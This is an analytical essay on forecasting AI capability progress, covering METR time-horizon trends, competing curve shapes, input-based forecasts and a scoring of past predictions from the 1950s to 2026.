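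In January 2026, Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent progress might have been faster. By early March, the leading system was already at about 12 hours, and she thought her software forecasts for the year were much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had so few long tasks.

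### When the long tasks ran out

METR had built its tasks for weaker systems. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less. The January revision raised the number of tasks longer than that from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the top of the range for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

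When a system completes nearly every task, its estimated 50% horizon depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve beyond them. Modelling choices that hardly affected GPT-4's estimate then begin to matter. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme. Correcting the mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

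In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with its warning about horizons above 16 hours. By August it had added no further models, and horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 were still missing. The series is therefore little help in judging whether Cotra's forecast for December was right, or in testing any curve whose predictions begin to differ from those of the others after the spring of 2026.

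METR resumed the series in November with tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially. The models were weaker where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend has thus continued longest on work that a computer can check, which is also the easiest work to train on.

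The difference matters to anyone who extends the trend to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. Naam concludes that the popular charts badly mislead people about both current ability and its growth.

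METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, but if the horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter, it would still double just as often. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October, though four months is a short period. The 80% threshold also makes systems look worse at real work. If more than a fifth of the requests staff make are impossible as stated, no system can succeed 80% of the time at any task length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his comparison.

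### S-shaped curves

No measure can grow exponentially for ever, so many people expect AI progress to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises exponentially, straightens and then flattens. One common version is:

h(t) = γ / (1 + e^(−δ(t − t₀)))

Here h is the horizon, γ the ceiling, δ the early growth rate and t₀ the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and the horizon is half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly an ordinary exponential, γe^(−δt₀) × e^(δt). Data from that period can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not to separate the ceiling from the date of the inflection. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early curve almost unchanged. At 196.5 days per doubling, a ceiling a thousand times higher would fit the same early data with an inflection less than five and a half years later. METR gives this ambiguity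 as a reason for not fitting such a curve.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, the February 2026 paper that proposed a plateau, argues that the data had already passed the inflection. It fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 leading systems, the latest from November 2025, and dated the inflection to 6 June 2025. METR had put o3 at 94 minutes in April of that year and Grok 4 at 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 to 110 minutes at the inflection. Its ceiling was twice that, or about three and a half hours. About two weeks after the paper's date, METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, and even the low end of the range was well above that ceiling.

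The curve had fitted the old data closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the paper measured errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest systems. A 10% error on a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the sum of squares, while predicting zero for GPT-4's five-minute horizon adds only 25. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a given percentage error counts the same for every system. The paper acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair, and says it aims to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own.

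The paper's second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a system's horizon as the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-shaped curve. It puts the inflection point for base ability in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. Until about July 2026 its projections were close to METR's seven-month exponential trend, so they underestimated Opus 4.6, but no more than the trend did. After that they level off. The two forecasts diverged just when METR's old tasks had stopped giving reliable measurements. The continued growth in the November update counts against the plateau.

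Even so, the model explains how exponential growth could arise from technologies that each reach a limit. The paper proves that the product of several S-shaped components with evenly spaced inflections grows rapidly until the last inflection and then flattens. Aircraft speed records similarly rose as propellers gave way to turbojets and then to ramjets, and stopped rising when nobody built a successor. The AI model plateaus because it includes only two components. Whether a third will come is the same question as whether another large jump will arrive, and the paper leaves that to people who know the field.

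### Curves that bend upwards

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave substantial weight to the opposite shape, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. In one version each takes 10% less. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take:

T(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1

As n grows, this approaches 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite after a finite time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that happens after 45 months.

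| Time elapsed | Constant 4.5-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3-fold | 7.7-fold |
| 2 years | 40-fold | 150-fold |
| 3 years | 256-fold | 40,000-fold |
| 45 months | 1,024-fold | infinite |

The two curves differ by about a fifth after one year, far less than the uncertainty in any one system's horizon, but by a factor of more than 150 after three years. A forecaster who waits for the data to show which curve fits better will have little time left to use that result.

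In June 2025 the blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which argued that this shape largely determined the result but had little evidence behind it. Because the curve reaches infinity in 10T whatever the starting level, the measured horizon hardly affects the forecast. Going from one hour to a working month takes 24 months on the curve above, and starting from one minute takes 34. With a constant doubling time, the lower start would add 27 months instead of 10. The critique also pointed out that a graph the group had shared publicly did not match the model.

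Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for the group, accepting several corrections, including the one about the graph, but defending the upward bend. The group argues that an AI able to do tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, which no exponential reaches, so the curve must bend upwards at some point if such an AI is possible. They also suspect that moving from one-year to two-year projects requires fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. Both arguments seem reasonable for the distant end of the curve, but neither shows that the bend had started by 2025 or that 10% is the right amount.

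The early record did not support the graph. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that its upward curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while that of GPT-5, released that August, was 25 minutes. The commenter called this strong evidence against the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph, which was the one readers saw in April 2025, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model as Lifland and Kokotajlo had meant to present it. The model did respectably by the second comparison.

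METR's data up to March 2025 fitted a constant doubling time much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which could mean either that they keep getting shorter or that they dropped once in 2024 and then stayed constant. METR's measurements became too imprecise before they could show which.

The forecasters have since conceded much of the general complaint. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls extrapolation from time horizons serviceable but lists two "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon, if any finite one, corresponds to automating a company's programming, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend should bend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought necessary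 for such automation from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change alone makes an exponential forecast about six months earlier.

In August they added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's central figures were a present speed of 2 times normal, a required speed of 20 times normal, and a five-month doubling time for the multiple minus 1. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This target is easier to define than a time horizon, but the starting point is less certain. If the present speed is only 1.2 times normal, the same calculation gives a date about a year later. Their three methods gave similar dates, which they found somewhat encouraging, but the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods.

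### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that a trend's age may be some guide to its future even when nobody understands why the trend exists. He accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but notes that forecasters often announce the end too soon. The February 2026 S-curve paper is first on his list of examples. United Nations projections repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and official energy forecasts repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off.

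His default is Lindy's law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has lasted already. Suppose an observer comes upon a trend at a random point in its life. If its age is a, the chance that it lasts at least another r years is:

a/(a + r)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes it seven years old. The chance that it ends within two years is then 1 − 7/9, or 22%, the figure he gives. He writes that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median. The average is infinite because extremely long runs, though unlikely, dominate it.

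The rule supports three-year extrapolation less than its use against sceptics suggests, because it gives a seven-year-old trend a 30% chance of ending within three years. Its estimate also depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If the trend is the faster growth since 2024, it is about three years old at the end of 2026 and has a 50% chance of ending within another three. Counting from the start of AI research in the 1950s would give a far more durable but much vaguer trend.

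People rarely encounter trends at random moments either. They argue about whether a trend will continue once it has become striking or expensive, which may be when it is closest to a limit. Alexander's examples of premature announcements would also be less persuasive beside an equally long list of trends that stopped on schedule or early. And the rule doesn't predict what happens after a trend ends. AI progress could slow down or speed up, which would require opposite preparations.

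Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance and says that understanding the process is better. He asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain it with a model or accept the default. That is fair, but the same request applies to anyone who predicts that growth will continue for a decade. Popper's distinction between laws and trends also supports asking for a model, because a trend depends on conditions, and people know a good deal about the conditions of AI progress.

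### Why the growth rate may change

Some of those conditions can't continue at their recent pace. AI companies have improved their systems partly by multiplying the computing power they use, but if spending on chips and power stations kept multiplying every year, it would soon exceed what any company can raise. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. In February 2026 they estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier, though they stressed how little outsiders know.

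If that is right, horizons grew very fast during a period when the largest training runs did not grow much. One explanation is better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same computing power. Kaplan wrote for Anthropic in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had put the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. Kaplan's account suggests that estimates built on public compute figures could be too low, because overestimating the computing power behind a model means underestimating how efficient its training was.

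Computing power still matters. Kaplan also called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which ideas work. A shortage of chips could therefore slow algorithmic progress as well.

AI systems may also be changing the rate of progress by doing AI research. METR examined this with access to internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the gain over a given period, so a 330-fold gain over three years would become roughly 110,000-fold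 if the doubled pace applied to time horizons and lasted throughout.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. It was still free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence.

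Google DeepMind's October 2026 report found no significant overall acceleration. According to Decrypt's article on it, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

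Both statements could be true. If each new advance takes more work than the last, a company may need growing help from AI just to keep its old pace. AI would then be a major factor in progress even though progress had not accelerated. It is also possible that the pace changed after the report. Given the disagreement, the direction of any recent change in the drift is fairly clear at one company and doubtful at another.

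### Forecasting from inputs

Extrapolating a trend on its own means assuming that everything behind it will keep changing as before. In a conditional forecast, the forecaster states an assumption about each input. Suppose computing power has grown fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold. Together, these gains have multiplied effective compute (the computing power that older algorithms would have needed for the same result) by 24 each year, which is 4.6 doublings. A horizon that doubles every 131 days doubles 2.8 times a year, so each doubling of effective compute has come with about 0.61 doublings of the horizon. If that ratio holds, forecasts of the horizon will vary widely with the growth assumed for each input.

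| Assumption for the next three years | Growth in effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Growth in the horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs grow as before | 24-fold | 131 days | 330-fold |
| Computing power grows only 1.5-fold a year | 9-fold | 189 days | 55-fold |
| Algorithms improve twice as fast | 144-fold | 84 days | 8,800-fold |
| Both of these changes happen | 54-fold | 104 days | 1,500-fold |

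The first row is identical to the bare extrapolation, because steady inputs give a steady trend. The other rows show what a forecaster would have to assume to expect a different result. Stating these assumptions also makes the forecast easier to correct. If the horizon falls short in 2027, the forecaster can check whether computing power grew more slowly than assumed or whether the ratio of 0.61 has changed. Someone with only a fitted line would know just that the forecast had missed.

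The conditional forecast also has weaknesses. The ratio is a fitted trend too, and a new training method could change it. The second row is probably too optimistic, since less computing power for experiments would also slow the improvement of algorithms. The forecaster still has to predict the inputs. Investment plans and data-centre construction can be used to partly anticipate computing power a year or two ahead, but nobody has comparable information about algorithms.

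The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress with a model based on effective compute that includes feedback from AI research. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up that large by then. Either something unlikely had happened, the model was wrong, or METR's estimate was too high. The low end of METR's range was much less unlikely under the model.

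They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the estimate. The median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers became February 2027. When they also required the histories to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in most of the histories that passed the first filter. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. All of these dates assume that companies do not deliberately slow down. They differ by more than a year even though a single group produced them using much of the same evidence.

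## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

People have been predicting when AI would reach particular milestones since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed, though forecasts for 2027 or 2028 can't be scored yet. Some forecasters extended a measured trend, such as the ratings of chess programs. Others used their judgement to predict a test score or a company's revenue a year or two ahead. The best-known forecasts, which gave a date for human-level AI, have the worst reputation and are the hardest to score.

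### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. The experts' dates varied widely and looked no different from non-experts' dates or from predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast in both groups put AI 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also found no evidence for the old joke that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey of experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom likewise remark that predictions cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when people are asked.

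A forecaster who believes human-level AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving should push the predicted date back a year for every year that passes without it, so a receding date doesn't prove ignorance. If the median wait was always 20 years, the chance of seeing no human-level AI between 1956 and 2012 was about 14%, so the long wait is evidence against that forecast but doesn't refute it. The wide disagreement among experts is a stronger reason to doubt their forecasts, because they can't all have been right.

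The forecasts settled so far were also bound to look too optimistic, because until human-level AI exists, only dates that came too early can be proved wrong. A forecast of 2010 has failed, but nobody can yet tell whether 2150 is too late.

In a report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined past AI forecasts because of a common view that AI has been repeatedly overhyped and that people should discount current forecasts accordingly. But not all early researchers were rash. According to AI Impacts, the median answer in Donald Michie's 1972 survey put human-level AI 50 years away. That is further off than the typical answer in recent surveys.

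Recent forecasts have moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that, between two surveys a year apart, the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is hard to explain unless respondents expect very slow adoption. Changing the wording within a single definition can also shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, general AI went from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025.

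Forecasters should revise their forecasts when news arrives, but they should not be able to predict the direction of the revision. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance by 2030 and expects to say 20% next year should say 20% now. Years of revisions in one direction therefore suggest that forecasters reacted too slowly, although a run of real surprises could produce the same pattern.

### Kurzweil's and Hanson's extrapolations

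In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil extrapolated the rising ratings of the best chess programs and expected a computer to beat the world champion by about 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Kurzweil did less well when he had to guess how people would use a technology rather than extrapolate a measured trend. In 1999 he expected that by 2009 people would produce most text by dictating to computers, but they still typed most of it.

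Kurzweil also made a forecast in 1999 that hasn't resolved yet. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recounts that Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations a second and combined this with Moore's law to predict human-level AI in 2029. That date is now close to the Metaculus forecast, which is interesting but doesn't show that Kurzweil was right.

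The economist Robin Hanson had no measured series to extend, so he asked specialists how far their fields had come. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he judged that in the parts of AI he knew best, researchers had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, and that progress had not noticeably sped up. Colleagues with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. At that rate, human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps many centuries. Over the next five years, Hanson put the question to other specialists, asking about each field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier so that they could not redefine it around their successes.

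| Field | Specialist and year | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

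The forecast for language was the most clearly wrong. Extending Cardie's estimate in a straight line puts human-level ability in 2093, but AI systems in 2026 already translate, summarise and discuss long documents about as well as a competent person for most everyday purposes. The low figure for robotic grasping has proved more accurate, since robots still handle unfamiliar objects much less well than people do.

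The extrapolation failed mainly because it assumed that the field would cover the same share of the distance in every period. If the share covered doubles every five years, a field at 10% needs another 17 years instead of 180. Growth like this was plausible because researchers' computing power had grown roughly a thousandfold in those twenty years. Continuing that growth for 380 years would multiply it by 10⁵⁷, while Erdil estimates that all the useful computation in the evolution of the brain took at most 10⁴⁵ operations. A forecast of 380 more years therefore makes sense only if computing power was not what held AI back.

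Hanson had asked experts about acceleration, which should have protected him from this mistake, but they noticed it late. When AI Impacts summarised his survey, only one of the six experts who had commented on acceleration had seen any. By 2016, specialists in language and robotics were telling him that progress had sped up within the previous five years.

The answer also depended on who was asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same method to a large 2016 survey and gets 36 years from all respondents, but 142 from those with at least twenty years in their subfield. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed that experts who named a date for human-level AI usually put it thirty or forty years away, while estimates of the fraction of the way covered so far implied centuries. Hanson's method extrapolated from experts' impressions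 of progress, which are a much weaker basis for a forecast than a series of chess ratings.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest with prizes for forecasting the best AI scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. The entrants came from Hypermind, a site that pays experienced forecasters for accurate probabilities. His *AI forecasting one year in* compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

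On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

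Better-paid forecasters also underestimated progress on MATH. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Google's researchers published the MATH result on the day the question closed. The record until then was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if they had published a day later. Simple extrapolation would not have helped either, because there was hardly any trend to extend. A commenter suggested looking at other new benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters could not have used such cases to date the jump, but the cases would have justified a much wider range.

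Forecasters who took the jump seriously did better the following year. Steinhardt registered forecasts in July 2022, and *AI forecasting two years in* reports the results. The 2023 score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each might add. The Metaculus forecasts were about as good as his.

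Judgement beat mechanical extrapolation on MATH. Extending the previous year's gain, measured in log odds, would have predicted a score of at least 93%, which was too high. On MMLU, the Hypermind forecasters' median of 72.5% was too low. Steinhardt estimated that combining two techniques that existed at the time would already have given 74.2%, and GPT-4 later scored about 86%.

### The 2022 tournament

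In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the subjects, and others were superforecasters, meaning people with excellent records on questions about world events. The institute has since scored the 38 questions that have been settled, and reports the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

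| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had already had evidence of faster progress in mathematics. Early in the tournament, their 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, although Google's model had just scored 50%. According to Steinhardt's review, they had not accounted for that result, perhaps because they ran short of time. The AI experts had accounted for it.

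The tournament's forecasts can be compared directly with simple extrapolation, but only across all subjects together. Individual forecasters did no better than an algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the assumption of no change, but it did not beat the algorithm that extended the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, both of which favour simple rules. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

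### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts from a survey of 421 people, whom the publication AI Digest recruited mostly from its readers. They forecast the best results AI systems would achieve by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, and on tests of machine-learning research, programming, cybersecurity and computer use.

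| Measure | Near the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

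These are good forecasts of test scores. The respondents were unusually bullish, with half of them expecting AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, so a year of fast progress favoured their forecasts. Within the group, however, those who expected such machines soon did no better on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. The worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, where some respondents reasoned from the test's difficulty rather than extrapolating from past scores. On revenue, extrapolation would still have produced too low a forecast. The true starting figure was about $6.4 billion, so even the tripling that some respondents expected would have given only $19 billion.

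In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts, including his own, with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. In August 2025 he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. The best score passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year early. He had expected faster progress than most of the forecasting panel he belonged to. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment.

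Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was lower than the AI Digest respondents' forecast, although his was for a date a year later and he had seen about seven more months of progress. He attributes such errors to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often settled halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as tiny, although it is proportionally as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. He corrected both by the end of 2025 and says that his later forecasts were more accurate.

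Extrapolating FrontierMath scores from the end of 2025 would have been more accurate than the 32% forecast, but the result depends on the starting point. A straight line in log odds from the 24% score that followed o3 to the 40.7% at the end of 2025 gives 55% for September 2026. Starting from the 2% score only weeks earlier gives 91%, close to the actual 94%. METR's long-run trend also underestimated progress in 2026, so using a mechanical rule did not guarantee a good forecast.

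Forecasts were most wrong about research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. That was roughly as many years away as in the survey a year earlier. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new idea.

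Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and later put it at about 75%. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks four of five settled claims by prominent people as misses, including a claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. However, five high-profile claims are a poor sample. Todd judges company leaders less harshly and finds that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

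### Which tasks come next

Erdil objects to forecasting from what AI can do now because people who do so tend to expect better or cheaper versions of the same abilities. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne argued that computers would do best where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that work without such rules. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, and generative models arrived soon after. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, includes none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as answering questions, programming and mathematics.

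Erdil's main recent example is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. It assumes that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and that automation would cut their total cost by about 15%. Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a better language model, but he thinks it leaves out the tasks that AI can't do yet, from which he expects most of the gains. The ten years are not over, so it is too early to judge the estimate's accuracy.

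Forecasters still misjudge particular tasks. In January, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) called it unlikely that AI would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. An Anthropic model finished Pokémon Red in May, after months of play, and in June another finished a related game in about 50 hours.

Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but a poor one for tasks on which AI scores near zero. The scored forecasts mostly fit this view. Forecasters did fairly well on SWE-bench Verified, where AI already solved more than half the problems, and very badly on MATH in 2022, on the Olympiad and on open research problems. FrontierMath in 2025 is only a partial exception, because o3 had raised the score from 2% to 24% before many respondents answered.

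For tasks where performance is still near zero, Erdil would reason from the human brain. He supposes that finding algorithms as good as the brain's will take a total amount of computation between what researchers have used so far, perhaps 10³⁰ operations, and an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ based on evolution. If every power of ten in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the fifteen, which gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model. The answer follows almost directly from the assumed range, and the thousandfold increase is itself an extrapolated trend. The method also has no track record to compare with the failures of simple extrapolation, since Kurzweil's forecast using a version of it is for 2029 and can't be scored yet.

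### How many separate tests the record contains

Forecasters have often underestimated AI since 2021, but many of the misses share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the outcomes always occurred together, the chance could be as high as 1 in 43. The corresponding figures for the experts are 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The right figure for each group is presumably between these extremes, since better language models raised all four results.

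Two developments caused most of the large misses. Larger language models that worked step by step caused those in the forecasts for 2022 and 2023. The reasoning models that followed from 2024 caused those on FrontierMath, the Olympiad, programming and probably revenue. A forecaster who didn't anticipate the faster trend after 2024 would have been wrong on all four, so dozens of failed questions may reflect only two or three separate errors.

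Older results support this reading because they show no such consistent bias. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates that 352 experts gave in 2016 for 32 milestones with what had happened by 2023, and concludes that the experts were about right overall. A forecaster who now adds a fixed correction for underestimating AI assumes that the next shared surprise will be in the same direction as the last two.

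### Unpredictable progress or a discounted trend

No available trend pointed to 50% on MATH in 2022, and revenue in 2025 exceeded what its past growth suggested. These misses support the view that progress can change pace without warning. But other forecasters missed despite having the relevant information. The superforecasters overlooked a published score of 50%, the Hypermind entrants forecast a score below what existing techniques could reach, and the Cybench respondents set aside the benchmark's trend.

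Todd's error lies between these. He saw the faster trend and gave it about half weight, which was sensible with only a year of data. As with technology costs, a short record is weak evidence about the drift. If he had trusted the new rate completely and progress had returned to the old one, his central forecast would have been just as wrong. A forecaster in his position should have given a range wide enough to include both trends. Todd did so in three of the five forecasts he scored. In the other two, progress was faster than his range allowed.

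Forecasters often give ranges that are too narrow. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for 90% ranges on questions about AI, including how well it would do in a programming contest by 2027. The ranges on that question were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the answer, whatever it turned out to be, so the forecasters were overconfident as a group. This miscalibration would have occurred even if AI progress had been perfectly regular.

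AI has supplied far too few independent outcomes for a proper test of forecasters' calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 90% ranges for ten independent questions will miss three or more about 7% of the time. With forty independent questions, ten misses would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster would miss at least that many only about once in 200 attempts. That evidence would be much weaker if the errors were correlated, as they are likely to be across AI benchmarks.

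The questions would have to cover several periods, use measures that do not all depend on the same few models, and include tasks on which AI still scores near zero, since forecasters have done worst on those. Someone would also have to record a plain extrapolation at the start, including its scale and starting date, because the FrontierMath example shows how much freedom a forecaster has to choose these afterwards. The scoring should also reward precision, since calibration alone is easy to achieve. If a shared surprise occurs every two or three years, collecting twenty separate tests from AI alone would take about half a century.
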